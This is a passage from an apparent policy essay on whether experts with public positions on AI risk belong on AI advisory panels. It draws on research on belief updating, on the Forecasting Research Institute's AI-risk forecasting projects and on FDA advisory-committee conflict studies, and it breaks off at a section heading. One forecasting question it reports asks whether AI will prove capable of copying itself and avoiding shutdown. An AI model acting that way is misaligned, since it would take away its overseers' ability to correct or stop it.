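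Professionals may behave similarly. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and reported in 1997 that banks were more likely to recognise bad loans after senior managers had left. The new managers may have found it easier to admit mistakes that were not their own, although newcomers also gain by blaming losses on their predecessors. Either way, an expert who signed a letter has much less to lose by changing course than a banker who has to answer for a bad loan.

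### Reading mixed evidence

Advisers spend much of their time reading studies, and the best-known experiment on how opinions affect the way people read them dates from 1979. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not.

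Guess and Coppock (2020) reproduce the original experiment's figures in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Edwards (1996), whose own research started from this experiment, uses the term "prior belief effect" for people's habit of finding evidence stronger when it agrees with them, and warns that it can keep opposing camps from ever agreeing.

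The difference in ratings has held up well, but the hardening of opinion has not. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students to report how their opinions had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found that mixed evidence moves the two sides further apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people moved from a moderate position to an extreme one, but infrequently.

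Guess and Coppock also repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people online and got similar results. They attribute these results to the design, in which everyone read the same mixture of evidence and there was no comparison group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people read for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence, including those with extreme views. Each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale among people with extreme views and by 0.24 among moderates. Each study in favour raised it by 0.25 among moderates and by 0.15 among people with extreme views, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

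The 1979 figures also suggest a risk for panels of specialists. After reading only the result of the study against deterrence, both camps moved against the death penalty, supporters by 0.7 points and opponents by 0.9. Supporters moved back after they read about the study's methods and the criticisms of it. Experts know far more about methods than students do, so they can find more reasons to dismiss a result they dislike, and laboratory tests of AI models offer plenty of them.

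It can be sensible to distrust a study because it contradicts a well-founded belief. When physicists reported in 2011 that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light, most of their colleagues suspected an equipment fault, and the main cause turned out to be a loose cable. Lord, Ross and Lepper also did not ask anyone to take a public stand. They chose students with strong private opinions, which an expert who has never signed a public statement may also have.

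### Forecasters with one big theory

Starting in the 1980s, Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and compared them with what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who combine many ideas and qualify them all.

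In Tetlock's study, foxes, who draw on many ideas, forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities, where they knew enough to defend almost any prediction. They also changed their minds less when their predictions failed, saying that the predicted outcome had nearly happened or would happen later. Tetlock had promised the forecasters anonymity, so strong theories seem to make people slow to change their minds even when their public reputations are not at stake.

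Tetlock also found that the experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than the rest. Publicity may have made them overconfident, or journalists may prefer people who sound certain. If journalists prefer certainty, an agency that appoints well-known experts will get more hedgehogs even if speaking in public doesn't change anyone's judgment. Hedgehogs can be on either side of the AI debate.

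### Two attempts to settle the argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI and tracked whether they changed their minds. The first time was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It involved 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. They exchanged arguments in several stages and could earn money by persuading others. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

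In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants searched for evidence confirming their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations for the stalemate. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question in the meantime. Others blamed the comment threads, or suspected that belonging to rival teams made people stubborn. Another commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Public commitment explains the stalemate poorly, since one participant remembered teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames,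 and anonymous people have little reputation to protect.

The second attempt, in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, was far more intensive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls among 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 worried participants were all subject experts. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the Effective Altruism movement had recommended them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

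The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. In odds, which treat small and large probabilities more evenly, the worried median fell from 333 times the sceptical median to 208 times, closing only 8% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Many participants also said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they heard.

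The two sides agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. They also gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years (40% for the worried side, 30% for the sceptics). They disagreed about when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future (2045 for the worried side, 2450 for the sceptics), how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

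By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress AI went on to make on four benchmarks, while the experts had given it 24.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The short-term results therefore cannot show which group should have changed its view on extinction risk.

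According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date that researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a study published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Those surveys did not follow individuals, and 2047 is 24 years after 2023, which fits forecasters' old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. Newer evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which does follow individuals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a post the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, reports the panel's first repeat of a question, originally asked in the summer of 2025. Experts apparently do revise their forecasts when asked again, but filling in a survey is much easier than retracting an article.

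### Experts who changed their minds in public

Some AI experts have publicly reversed their views. Yoshua Bengio had long thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he signed the pause letter four months after ChatGPT's release and told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that same month and told The New York Times that he had once thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Both had built their careers on the technology they now warned about, so a long public record does not make a change of mind impossible.

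Cases like these cannot show how often experts change their minds. Calculating a rate would require counting everyone who took a position and then met evidence that should have altered it, and nobody has that count. Ten reversals would be a lot among 50 such people but very few among 5,000. Newspapers report a famous scientist's reversal and ignore colleagues whose views stay the same, while people who change quietly may simply stop giving interviews. Even when someone reverses dramatically, we cannot tell whether they would have changed sooner without a position to defend.

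In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 scientists who had agreed to run studies jointly with their opponents, and 29 replied. Ten said that opinions had shifted, seven said they had not, and 12 said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side's theory, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a joint project, so the most stubborn scientists are probably missing from the sample.

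### When staying put is reasonable

An expert whose view hasn't changed can reply that no decisive evidence has appeared. In the formula, evidence that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true has a *B* of 1 and should change nobody's view, whatever their *k*. One of the neutral arbiters whom Isch and colleagues questioned had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that the results had not warranted it.

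This reply is fairly strong for the 2023 collaboration. Its participants searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI capable of copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. If years of new evidence on a leading question would narrow the gap so little, eight weeks of argument could hardly have narrowed it much more. But each side also learned in those weeks that well-informed people disagreed with it. That is some evidence, and the sceptics gave it almost no weight.

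The reply is weaker for people whose forecasts have failed. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. After that, someone whose low estimate of the risk of catastrophe depended on slow progress should have raised it, but someone who mainly doubted that AI could kill everyone had much less reason to. An agency would need to know why these two people held their opinions to tell them apart.

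Commitment effects are easier to identify when experts have said in advance what would persuade them. Sceptics in the collaboration were typically unconvinced by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. A sceptic who said this in 2023, saw such a demonstration in 2026 and then found a reason to disregard it might well be showing a commitment effect.

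### How large the effect is likely to be

No study has cleanly tested this effect on professionals, so its size is a matter of judgment. The evidence supports a modest effect. Experts who have spoken publicly still move in the direction of the evidence, though probably more slowly than they would have otherwise. Public commitment cut errors by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters among Deutsch and Gerard's students, but they were resisting strangers' opinions about the lengths of lines. Guess and Coppock's participants kept updating despite extreme views. Tetlock's hedgehogs and the anonymous forecasters of 2022 were professionals who updated very little, but they had no public position to defend.

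Even a substantial commitment effect would usually matter less than which adviser is chosen. If speaking in public halves the weight an adviser gives to unwelcome evidence (a *k* of 0.5), and evidence with a *B* of 4 arrives during the adviser's term, the adviser's odds will be off by a factor of two. The odds given by the median sceptic and the median worried participant in 2023 began a factor of 333 apart. Those groups were chosen for their disagreement, but even two experts who put a risk at 5% and 20% differ in their odds by a factor of almost five.

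The balance changes over a long term of office or in a fast-moving field. If the evidence adds up to a *B* of 100 over several years, an adviser who gives it half weight is wrong by a factor of ten. Evidence about AI now accumulates quickly, so the same slowness to respond to it could do more harm on an AI panel than on most drug committees. Excluding people who have signed letters would not prevent this. The FDA records how each member votes, so an adviser who joins without a public position may have one after the first meeting.

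## Financial ties and votes on FDA committees

The FDA's voting records also let researchers test the assumption behind its rules on financial ties, that such ties change how advisers vote. Anyone who wants to keep signatories off an AI panel can cite those rules as a model. The model is less persuasive if financial ties have only a small effect on votes, or one that researchers cannot separate from the effect of expertise.

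### The first two analyses

In 2001 the consumer group Public Citizen threatened to sue the FDA for telling the public too little about its advisers' finances. The group's Peter Lurie then led a study of the financial disclosures in meeting transcripts. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covered 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict, and at 22% more than half of the committee members had one. Only about 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal.

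Lurie's team used one question from each of the 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. They separated ties to the drug's maker, called the sponsor, from ties to a competitor. They calculated a relative risk, which is the share of members with a tie who voted for the drug divided by the share of members without a tie who did. A relative risk of 1.2 means that members with a tie were 20% more likely to vote yes. In 34 of the 76 votes, the members were unanimous, so there was no difference to measure. Many other meetings had no relevant ties, which left 11 meetings for comparing sponsor ties and 18 for competitor ties.

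The FDA disputed how Lurie's team interpreted the results and commissioned a larger analysis from a contractor, Eastern Research Group. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) also covered medical devices and biological products such as vaccines, and extended the period to March 2008. They left out intellectual conflicts, which they called "difficult to quantify or analyze". The table shows the relative risks from both studies with 95% confidence intervals, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

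| Member's tie | 76 meetings, 2001–2004 | 172 meetings, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.21) |

In both studies, members with ties to the sponsor were less likely to favour the drug and members with ties to a competitor were more likely to, the opposite of what we would expect if money decided votes. However, the sponsor figures are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in the expected direction. A second method, which simulated how members with ties would have voted if the ties made no difference, also found that those with competitor ties cast more yes votes than expected (95 compared with 82.5 in the larger sample).

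The FDA concluded that its advisers tended to vote against their own financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested other explanations. Very few meetings involved sponsor ties, and the FDA may have screened such ties more strictly, so that only the weaker ones remained. They also suggested that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, the ties predict votes because they identify people who already favour the industry, and the payments themselves may have no effect. With such a selection effect, an agency that banned the payments but appointed the same people would see the same votes.

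Both studies also recalculated the votes without the members who had ties. In Lurie's sample, removing them would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Much of that imbalance is arithmetic. If a panel votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have ties, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 9 even though everyone agreed. When Ackerley and colleagues dropped the unanimous votes, removing members with sponsor ties made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

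Excluding everyone with a financial tie would have changed few outcomes. Lurie's team found no meeting at which the majority would have switched sides. In the larger sample, seven of 139 results would have changed. Four majorities would have become tied votes, and two tied votes would have been broken, one in each direction. Only one majority would have reversed, a 9–6 vote in May 2007 in favour of the nasal flu vaccine FluMist for young children.

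The most alarming figures come from a 2005 meeting on COX-2 painkillers, which neither analysis covered. Lurie and colleagues report that 93% of votes by people who had received consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of votes by people without conflicts, and that the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs if those with conflicts had been excluded. People remember this meeting because the result was so striking, so it is a poor guide to ordinary meetings. But it shows that financial ties can coincide with very large differences in votes on a close and important question.

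### Ties to the sponsor alone

If a member had ties to both the sponsor and a competitor, Lurie's team and the FDA's contractor counted that member in both groups, though such a person may have no clear financial interest either way. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, counted these members separately. The data cover 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions, cast by 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

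Members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.03). The p-value means that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if there were no real difference. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.48). Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97 (p = 0.005).

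An odds ratio of 4.97 does not mean that these members were five times as likely to vote yes. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 75% gives odds of 3. If *p* is a member's probability of voting yes without the tie, and *R* is the odds ratio, the probability with the tie is

*Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)

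For a member who would otherwise have a 50% probability, an odds ratio of 1.49 gives about 60% (1.49 / 2.49), and an odds ratio of 4.97 gives about 83% (4.97 / 5.97). The effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability, as the table shows.

| Tie | Odds ratio | Otherwise 20% likely to vote yes | Otherwise 50% | Otherwise 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 22% | 54% | 73% |
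| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 27% | 60% | 78% |
| Advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 55% | 83% | 92% |

The advisory board estimate is imprecise. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15 for the odds ratio, so a member who would otherwise have a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor could have anywhere from a 62% to a 94% chance. The committees answered about three questions per meeting, and a member's votes on the same drug are closely related, so the data contain far fewer than 15,739 independent judgments.

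Even a real effect of this size would seldom decide a vote. On a hypothetical panel of 13 where each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, the chance of a majority for the drug is 50%. One member with a sponsor-only tie raises it to about 52%, and one member from the sponsor's advisory board raises it to about 57.5%. A single member's vote decides the outcome only when the other 12 split evenly, which happens 23% of the time on this panel and probably less often on a real one, because members who have read the same trial results tend to agree. Several members tied to the same sponsor would have more influence.

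Pham-Kanter's result for sponsor ties conflicts less with the two earlier studies than it appears to. For someone who would otherwise vote yes 70% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 equals a relative risk of 1.11, barely above the top of the interval in the FDA's commissioned report. Pham-Kanter's study deserves more weight on this question because it covered many more meetings and had a cleaner comparison group.

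Some later studies found no link. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*, examined 476 votes at 34 meetings of the committee for gastrointestinal drugs between 1998 and 2018. The odds ratio for a tie to the sponsor was 1.18, but only 33 votes involved such a tie, and the confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 2.39, a range that includes both Pham-Kanter's 1.49 and no effect. The share of votes involving any conflict fell from about a third before 2006 to 10% or less in most later years, and no votes involved sponsor ties from 2006 onwards. Khan and colleagues cite two other null results, for cancer drugs from 2000 to 2014 and for all FDA committees from 2008 to 2014, and suggest that tighter rules may have reduced the industry's influence. If so, the studies from the 1990s and early 2000s do not describe the current system.

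### Expertise and the definition of a conflict

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, measured committee members' conflicts of interest in two ways and got opposite results. With the FDA's narrow measure, members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval, a relation that Cooper and Golec call consistent but weak. With a broader measure, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval.

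The reversal is hard to explain as a simple effect of money, since counting more ties should not turn a bias towards the sponsor into a bias against it. The broader measure may include many well-connected specialists who know enough to find fault with a company's evidence. Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as their expertise, influence how they vote.

The abstract of an earlier version of *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* reports "little significant evidence" that members vote in their financial interests, and names links with advocacy groups, along with expertise, as a source of bias for or against approval. The published abstract does not mention advocacy groups. The result may have weakened in revision, or the rewritten abstract may just omit it. The link is worth following up because joining an advocacy group is closer to signing a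 public letter than owning shares is, but it is too uncertain to use as evidence that advisers with public positions vote differently.

None of these comparisons shows who voted correctly. Golec and Cooper (2015) tried to find out in *Conflicts of Interest and Voting Relative to Benchmarks* by comparing more than 5,700 votes from 316 meetings with the FDA's later decisions and investors' reactions. Members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. Committees that included them were also less likely to surprise the stock market. Golec and Cooper concluded that limiting conflicts might lower the quality of the committees.

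Agreement with the FDA's decision and share price movements are both weak measures of a committee's judgment. The FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides, so agreement may show that the advice was influential rather than right. Investors try to predict the vote, and they can often read about members' waivers before the meeting. If they expect a biased vote and get one, share prices will barely move. The market test therefore measures how predictable a committee is, which doesn't show whether its advice is right.

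Most of the people in this dispute already had a stake or a position. Lurie's employer, Public Citizen, had campaigned for fuller disclosure, and the FDA paid for the report that cleared its own committees. Golec and Cooper published their report through the Searle Civil Justice Institute, whose board of overseers reviews its reports and at the time included an assistant general counsel of Pfizer. But Public Citizen gave its data to the FDA's contractor, which reproduced Lurie's figures almost exactly before extending them. The two sides could then agree on how committee members had voted while disagreeing about what the votes meant.

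### Excluding people with ties

In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant to advisers with financial conflicts. GAO notes that another law removed the cap in 2012, but waivers remained rare. From 2015 to 2024, the number granted each year never exceeded about 4% of the number of participants.

The 2007 law is the closest thing to an experiment on excluding a whole class of experts. According to Cooper and Golec, it effectively kept out members with conflicts, after which the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval became more common. If members with ties had been supporting drugs because of the money, excluding them should have reduced the number of votes for approval. The increase fits Golec and Cooper's 2015 warning that less expert members might misread the data and recommend drugs they should reject.

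Other changes after 2007 weaken the comparison. The Obama administration took further steps against conflicts of interest from 2009, companies submitted different drugs, and the FDA chose which of them to send to committees. A rise in approval votes could reflect better drugs or easier cases. The drop in expertise is easier to attribute to the law, because excluding the people whom companies hire tends to exclude the leading specialists.

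Excluding advisers with financial conflicts can leave a committee short of expertise. GAO reported in 2008 that FDA staff and former advisers generally agreed that the agency wanted the same experts that industry wanted for its research. Lurie and colleagues describe a meeting on the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar with no cardiologist on the panel, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. In a survey of FDA advisers, McComas (2005) found that many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts.

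The FDA may be partly responsible for the shortage. It relied heavily on word of mouth to find candidates, and GAO thought wider outreach might have eased the problem. Seven of the 16 committees in Lurie's study kept conflicts to 20% of appearances or fewer, so some panels could evidently be filled with few conflicted members. How much expertise a committee loses under an exclusion rule depends on how many qualified people remain and how hard the agency looks for them.

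Excluding people for their public statements on AI could also reduce a panel's knowledge, as Field's survey of AI experts suggested. The link is less direct than with financial ties, because drug companies seek out experts for what they know, while people sign letters for many reasons.

### Paid speakers and lay representatives

At FDA advisory committee meetings, financial ties are most strongly linked to the testimony of public speakers, who don't vote. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. The evidence on members' votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant association. But public speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to testify in favour of the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. At those ratios, a speaker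 who would be 50% likely to support the drug without a conflict would be 75% to 86% likely to support it with one.

The difference probably comes mostly from who attends. Companies can choose which patients to support, and the FDA has little control over who speaks. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances of a sponsor flying a speaker to a meeting. A patient whom a drug has helped will usually praise it whether or not the company pays for the flight, so the company can influence the testimony by choosing whom to support, without changing anyone's mind. An official who appoints AI advisers according to the letters they signed can shape a panel in the same way, even if no money is involved and every adviser is sincere.

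Most committees also include a consumer representative and a patient representative, who speak for people outside the profession and usually vote. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, traced these representatives' links to advocacy groups at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group funded by drug companies. On the nervous system committee, consumer representatives had links to such groups at 89% of meetings. At 11% of all the meetings studied, a representative's group had received money that year from the sponsor of the product under review, and the committees often did not disclose these links.

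Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these links affected votes, but their finding weakens the studies that did, because those studies would normally count such a representative as having no financial conflict. Suppose members with ties vote yes 60% of the time and members without ties 50%. If a fifth of the members counted as having no ties actually have them, that group will vote yes 52% of the time, and the measured gap will shrink from 10 points to 8. Hidden ties therefore tend to make the effect of money look smaller than it is, if they affect votes the same way disclosed ties do.

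### Why the votes cannot prove that money was the cause

Every study of members' votes compares people who chose to work with a company with people who did not, and the two groups differ in more than money. Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that ties to industry may go along with relevant expertise, so they collected members' degrees, ages, specialities and scientific work to examine the two together. A cardiologist who has run trials of a class of drugs may vote for the newest one because of the fees, or because years of treating patients with similar drugs have shown that the drugs work.

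The odds ratio of 4.97 for sponsor-only advisory board members is especially open to this objection. Companies want advisers who believe in their products, and experts who think a drug is useless are unlikely to help develop it, so part of the gap surely existed before any payment. Serving on the board could then widen it through money, loyalty, or greater familiarity with the company's data. Vote records cannot show how much of the gap comes from prior views and how much from board service.

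Profession is also linked to votes, at least as strongly as most financial ties are. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) analysed 521 votes. Members who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians, such as engineers and bioethicists, had 2.4 times physicians' odds of voting against a device. Each additional meeting a member had attended raised the odds of voting against by about 10%. These figures should not be compared directly with Pham-Kanter's, which come from different committees, but they show how easily a difference between professions could be mistaken for an effect of money.

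Other problems make the effect of money look too small. The FDA recuses people with the most serious conflicts, so the studies mainly cover ties that its staff considered tolerable. Ackerley and colleagues counted a large consulting contract the same as a grant to a member's employer. Members also report their own interests, and some may leave things out. After an official reads a member's ties aloud, the member may even vote against the sponsor to look independent, although nobody has shown that this happens.

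A company can also influence a vote without paying any member. According to CSPI (2024), a consumer group that Lurie later led, the FDA and the drug company Biogen prepared a joint briefing document for the committee that reviewed Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. If such a document sways members, it sways those with and without financial ties, so a study that compares the two groups would find no difference and could miss the influence.

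Small shareholdings seem unlikely to influence many votes. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the companies' share prices. About 89% of the investments in Ackerley's data were worth $50,000 or less. If a meeting moved the price by 2%, the owner of a $50,000 holding would gain or lose $1,000, and one vote would only slightly change the chance of either outcome. Consulting is different because a company can stop hiring an adviser who disappoints it.

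A better test would follow the same person over time. If a member voted for more drugs after starting to advise their makers, and returned to the earlier voting pattern when the work ended, stable traits such as expertise and a general liking for the industry could not explain the change. Even then, the member might have taken the work because of a new interest in that kind of drug. Randomly assigning financial ties would rule out that explanation, but no agency is likely to do so.

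### Which ties have counterparts in AI

Shares, paid advisory roles and research grants all exist in AI, but the FDA evidence applies to them unequally.

The FDA findings on shares apply poorly to AI advisers. Most of the holdings in the FDA data were modest, whereas an employee or founder of an AI company may have most of their wealth in that company. A rule on training large models could also affect an AI company's value far more than one committee meeting affects a large drugmaker's. A study of advisers with $25,000 in drug stocks is therefore little evidence of how LeCun or Amodei would judge a rule when he has a company to protect.

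In AI policy, the closest match to an FDA committee member who sits on a company's advisory board is an outside expert who advises one AI developer or tests its models for a fee. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a paid role with a single company deserves much more suspicion than work for several competing ones. An agency could apply this distinction now, using only a list of each candidate's clients. The odds ratio of 4.97 is too imprecise, and too confounded by members' prior belief in the product, to use as a forecast for AI panels.

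**Research grants.** Grants are common in both fields, but there is less evidence on them than on other ties. Ackerley and colleagues did not separate grants from other ties in their analysis of votes, and a grant may go to a university department rather than to the adviser. In AI, some grants also come from philanthropies with strong views on catastrophic risk. These philanthropies have no product awaiting approval, so the FDA studies' division of ties into sponsor and competitor would miss their grants.

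An AI panel will also tend to face different questions. Lurie's team and the FDA's contractor analysed votes only at meetings about particular products, where it is clear which company gains from a yes vote. They left out meetings on general scientific questions, although in Lurie's sample conflicts were more common there (34% of appearances, against 23% at product meetings) and the transcripts described them in less detail. Governments mostly ask AI advisers general questions, such as whether to license the training of large models. Licensing would cost the biggest developers money but might also protect them from new competitors, so nobody could say with confidence which vote served an adviser's interest. The FDA evidence is a better guide when a panel considers one company's request, such as to release a particular model, because an adviser with ties to that company alone is in much the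 same position as the members in Pham-Kanter's study.

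## FDA panel members removed for their public views

Nobody has published a count of the members the FDA kept off a panel because of their opinions, so the evidence comes from a few cases reported in newspapers. The three that received close coverage were those of Curt Furberg in 2004, Sanjay Kaul in 2009 and Sidney Wolfe in 2011. All three were voting members of FDA committees and had publicly criticised a drug that was about to come up for review.

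### Furberg and the painkillers

In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke in people who took it for 18 months or longer. Pfizer sold two drugs of the same class, Bextra and Celebrex, and the FDA called a meeting for February 2005 to review all three. Furberg, a professor of public health at Wake Forest University, sat on the agency's drug safety committee. His analysis of Bextra, discussed at a heart conference in November 2004, showed the same doubling of risk among heart patients. Newspapers quoted him as saying that Bextra was "no different than Vioxx" and that Pfizer was trying to suppress the information, according to Fox News' *Bextra Critic Banned From FDA Meeting*. An FDA official phoned him that week and withdrew his invitation to the February meeting.

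No outsider is known to have asked for the removal. Pfizer dismissed the analysis as "unsubstantiated conclusions" but said it would never intervene in the FDA's process. California Healthline's *FDA Panel Member Removed from Review of COX-2 Inhibitors* gives the agency's reason, quoting Sandra Kweder, acting director of its office of new drugs. Kweder thought it would be difficult to expect someone who had already expressed a point of view, especially in a paper, to "be objective about the subject".

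The FDA then formally invited Furberg back, along with the whole drug safety committee, from which it had at first wanted only two members (Pink Sheet, *FDA COX-2 Review Will Include Input From Furberg*). On the eve of the meeting, the New England Journal of Medicine released an editorial in which Furberg argued for using these painkillers only briefly and at the lowest effective dose. He therefore arrived with a more prominent public position than the one for which the FDA had removed him.

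The panel voted 31–1 to keep Celebrex on the market, 17–13 with two abstentions to keep Bextra, and 17–15 to let Vioxx return. Each majority would have held without Furberg's vote, whichever way he voted.

### Kaul and the blood thinner

Kaul, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, specialises in evaluating clinical trials and belonged to the FDA's committee on heart and kidney drugs. In February 2009 the committee was due to consider Eli Lilly's blood thinner prasugrel. Public Citizen's *Letter to FDA About Safety of Prasugrel (Effient) and Removal of Advisory Committee Member* describes Lilly's main trial, which compared prasugrel with an older drug, clopidogrel, in 13,619 patients. In the trial, 9.3% of patients on prasugrel had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 11.2% of those on clopidogrel. But prasugrel also caused more bleeding. Excluding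 deaths related to bypass surgery, 21 patients on prasugrel bled to death, compared with five on clopidogrel.

Much of prasugrel's benefit came from preventing heart attacks within a day of a procedure to open the arteries, and most of those attacks showed up only as raised enzymes in a blood test. At a conference in November 2008, Kaul used several analyses to question how much some of the benefits mattered to patients. He predicted that it would be a "niche" product at best.

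Days before the meeting, Lilly contacted the FDA and suggested that Kaul had "an intellectual bias" against the drug, according to Janet Woodcock, the head of the agency's drug division (Perrone, 2009, *FDA Admits Error In Barring Doctor From Panel*). The trade magazine MM&M reported that the FDA said its own staff had come across five of Kaul's conference abstracts on the Friday before the meeting. Lower-level officials decided it was too late to assess the matter and dropped him from the panel, which voted 9–0 for prasugrel.

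Three weeks later the FDA admitted its mistake. Woodcock said that "errors were made by multiple parties", that the officials should have consulted their superiors, and that the agency had since found no unreasonable bias in Kaul. John Jenkins, the director of the office of new drugs, said that Kaul "was asking the right questions", according to *FDA Says Doctor Should Have Been on Prasugrel Panel*. The FDA then changed its screening for intellectual conflicts, and Kaul took part in nearly all its later meetings on new anti-clotting drugs.

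Had Kaul been present, the vote would presumably have been no worse for Lilly than 9–1, unless he had persuaded others. His absence probably affected the discussion more than the vote. In its letter, Public Citizen quoted a participant who compared the mood to a "family picnic". It also complained that the committee had advised against limiting the drug's use in patients over 75, even though 1.0% of them had died of bleeding on prasugrel and only 0.1% on clopidogrel. Public Citizen campaigns for stricter drug regulation, and Wolfe signed the letter, so its account of the mood is partisan. The FDA approved prasugrel in July 2009, but the label carries a boxed warning that doctors should generally not give the drug to people aged 75 or older.

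### Wolfe and the contraceptives

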